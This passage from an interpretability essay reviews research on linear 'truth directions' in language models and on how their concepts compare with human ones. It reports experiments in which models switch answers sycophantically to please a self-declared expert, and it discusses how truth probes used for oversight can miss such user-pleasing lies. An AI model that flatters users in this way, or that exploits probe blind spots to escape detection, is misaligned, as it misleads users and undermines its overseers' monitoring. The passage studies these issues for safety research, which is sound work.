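Marks and Tegmark's data also showed how a concept similar to truth, but different from it, can appear. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about which number is larger separated in the opposite direction from those about which is smaller. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction. Within the smaller model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposed in early layers, at right angles further on, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some directions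 may encode a "close association", like that between Beijing and China. Such an association goes with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in statements like "Beijing is not in China".

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this change layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B. They scored probes by the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means always ranking them backwards. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4 on. The probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated statements, but the problem disappeared in the middle layers. Whether a direction in this model passes Levinstein and Herrmann's test therefore depends on the layer.

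### How far the truth direction reaches

People apply the same concept of truth to arithmetic and to cities. Poulis and colleagues tested whether the probes also generalize this way, using statements that need several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these five-city statements scored 0.82 on new ones, while a probe trained on an easier two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city statements. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

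The failure with counting is more informative than the failure with arithmetic. A probe can learn to classify the five-city statements, so their activations contain relevant information, but it isn't along the direction found with easier statements. For the harder sums, the true and false statements were difficult to separate at all, so the model may not know the answers, and people who can't do a sum still have a concept of truth. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. Longer statements were also harder, so length may have contributed.

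The results also depend on the prompt. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" made the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without it. But with instructions like this, probes trained on single-step arithmetic transferred perfectly to simple facts. A network may compute a more general judgment of truth when the task requires one. If so, probing bare statements would underestimate how general its concept is.

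Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the wording of statements instead of their difficulty. They added typos, reordered sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in the score couldn't come from a probe's failure to transfer. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary training text, even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

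A few typos should not much change people's judgments of whether a statement is true, so this looks like a difference between the models and people. But when Haller and colleagues asked the models directly whether the statements were true, the answers also got worse. In the model they examined most closely, the answers declined more steeply than the probe scores. The models may have failed to understand the altered sentences, which would be a problem with reading rather than with the concept of truth.

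### One direction or several

Two studies from 2025 reached conflicting conclusions about whether truth has one direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* examined probes that predict whether a model's own answers are correct. Most pairs of probes from different tasks had dissimilar directions, though probes for different sets of factual questions transferred to one another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

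In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are partly right. They trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes for any one kind worked well on the others. They also trained a probe on all their domains together, and it worked on every one. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist.

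Part of the earlier disagreement came from how researchers compared directions. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, weights all 8,192 dimensions equally, although the activations vary substantially along fewer than 100 of them. When Ying and colleagues weighted the dimensions by how much the activations varied along them, the similarity of two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's data ($R^2$ = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity).

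A probe's success across all domains doesn't prove that the network has a single concept of truth. Suppose facts are at (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, while logical claims are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe that adds the two coordinates classifies everything correctly, even if no part of the network ever combines them. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could explain the results of an intervention on a smaller Llama model. Adding most of the specific directions slightly improved the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, but adding the general direction slightly worsened it. The general direction may therefore satisfy Harding's information criterion but not the use criterion. However, the test contained only factual questions, and the general direction also reflected sycophancy, so a fairer test would cover all the domains used to find it.

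### Truth, expectation and common assent

Nearly everyone would agree with the true statements of all five kinds, such as "A triangle has three sides." Researchers choose uncontroversial statements so that they can label them reliably, but this makes it almost impossible to tell whether a probe tracks truth or common agreement. Adding negated statements doesn't help, since people also agree that Paris is not in Australia. A better test would train the probe only on statements that most people get right, then test it on statements that most people get wrong. Even then, the probe might track what experts say, because the model's training data includes their corrections.

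Ying and colleagues separated truth from what a user expects. They told the model to play a dishonest person, so false statements followed the instruction and true ones violated it. They then counted the true statements as lies. Under this scoring, a probe that tracked literal truth should score near 0, and one that tracked compliance with the user's expectations should score near 1. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, which fits neither explanation.

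Probes trained on the other kinds of truth also detected sycophantic lying poorly. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted it as lying when the model switched to the user's answer. The probes did worse on chat models than on the same models before they were trained to act as assistants. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.74 before this training and 0.62 after it.

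The truth probe's lack of reaction may show that the model's concept of truth leaves out a kind of lying. But a model that changes its answer after hearing from someone with a doctorate may now treat the new answer as correct, as a person might. In that case, it wouldn't be lying, and the truth probe shouldn't react. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities, because its label is based on the assumption that the model still "believes" its first answer.

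On current evidence, likelihood alone doesn't explain the truth directions in the middle and later layers of larger models. These directions match the human concept well for short factual statements, but less well for statements that require counting or when truth conflicts with what the user wants. In all these cases, it remains plausible that the directions track common assent rather than truth.

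### Comparing whole sets of concepts

Tests of one concept can't show how much of human thinking a network shares. Two studies from 2025 compared many concepts at once, using the odd-one-out task and the 1,854 objects that Avitan and Golan later used in their simulations. An algorithm can use millions of odd-one-out choices to infer a few dozen dimensions, such as being an animal or being made of metal, that together account for the choices.

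Du and colleagues, in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), collected 4.7 million choices from language models, including some that also process images. The choices yielded 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret and similar to human ones. The dimensions also corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. However, the models relied more on semantic categories, while people combined these with visual features.

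In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner and colleagues applied the same approach to an image-recognition network and found the opposite imbalance. The network's dimensions were mostly visual, whereas people's were mostly about meaning. Some of the network's dimensions seemed to have a clear meaning when the researchers looked at example images, but differed substantially from human dimensions when the two were compared directly.

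These studies suggest that a network's training affects which human dimensions it lacks. An average similarity score is a poor guide to what is missing, because two networks could have the same score and lack different dimensions. Some of the similarity may come from the method, because the algorithm looks for the same kind of simple, additive dimensions in people and in networks.

### If only some concepts are shared

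Partial overlap would make the search for human concepts inside an AI system harder to check. Suppose a network shares 60 of 66 human dimensions. A researcher who tests a few dozen familiar concepts will probably find most of them, and may expect to find the next one too. But the concepts that matter most for oversight, such as deception, may not be typical of the ones tested, because they are harder to label and depend more on context than "animal" or "metal".

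A single concept can also be shared only in part. A probe might catch 98% of a model's ordinary factual errors but only 10% of the false answers it gives to please a user. On a test set with 950 errors of the first kind and 50 of the second, it would catch 936 of 1,000 and look reliable. If users then prompted the second kind so often that it made up half of all false answers, the same probe on the same network would catch only 54%. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still escape detection.

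A narrower label for a direction, such as "agrees with accepted answers to short factual questions" rather than "truth", would show users where the probe has worked. Researchers could then broaden the label one kind of case at a time, starting with cases that distinguish the human concept from its closest rivals.

The overlap can also be incomplete because a network has concepts that people lack. A probe needs labels, and people can't label examples of a concept they don't have. Searching for human concepts with linear maps would therefore miss these concepts, even if the network relied on them for its most important decisions.
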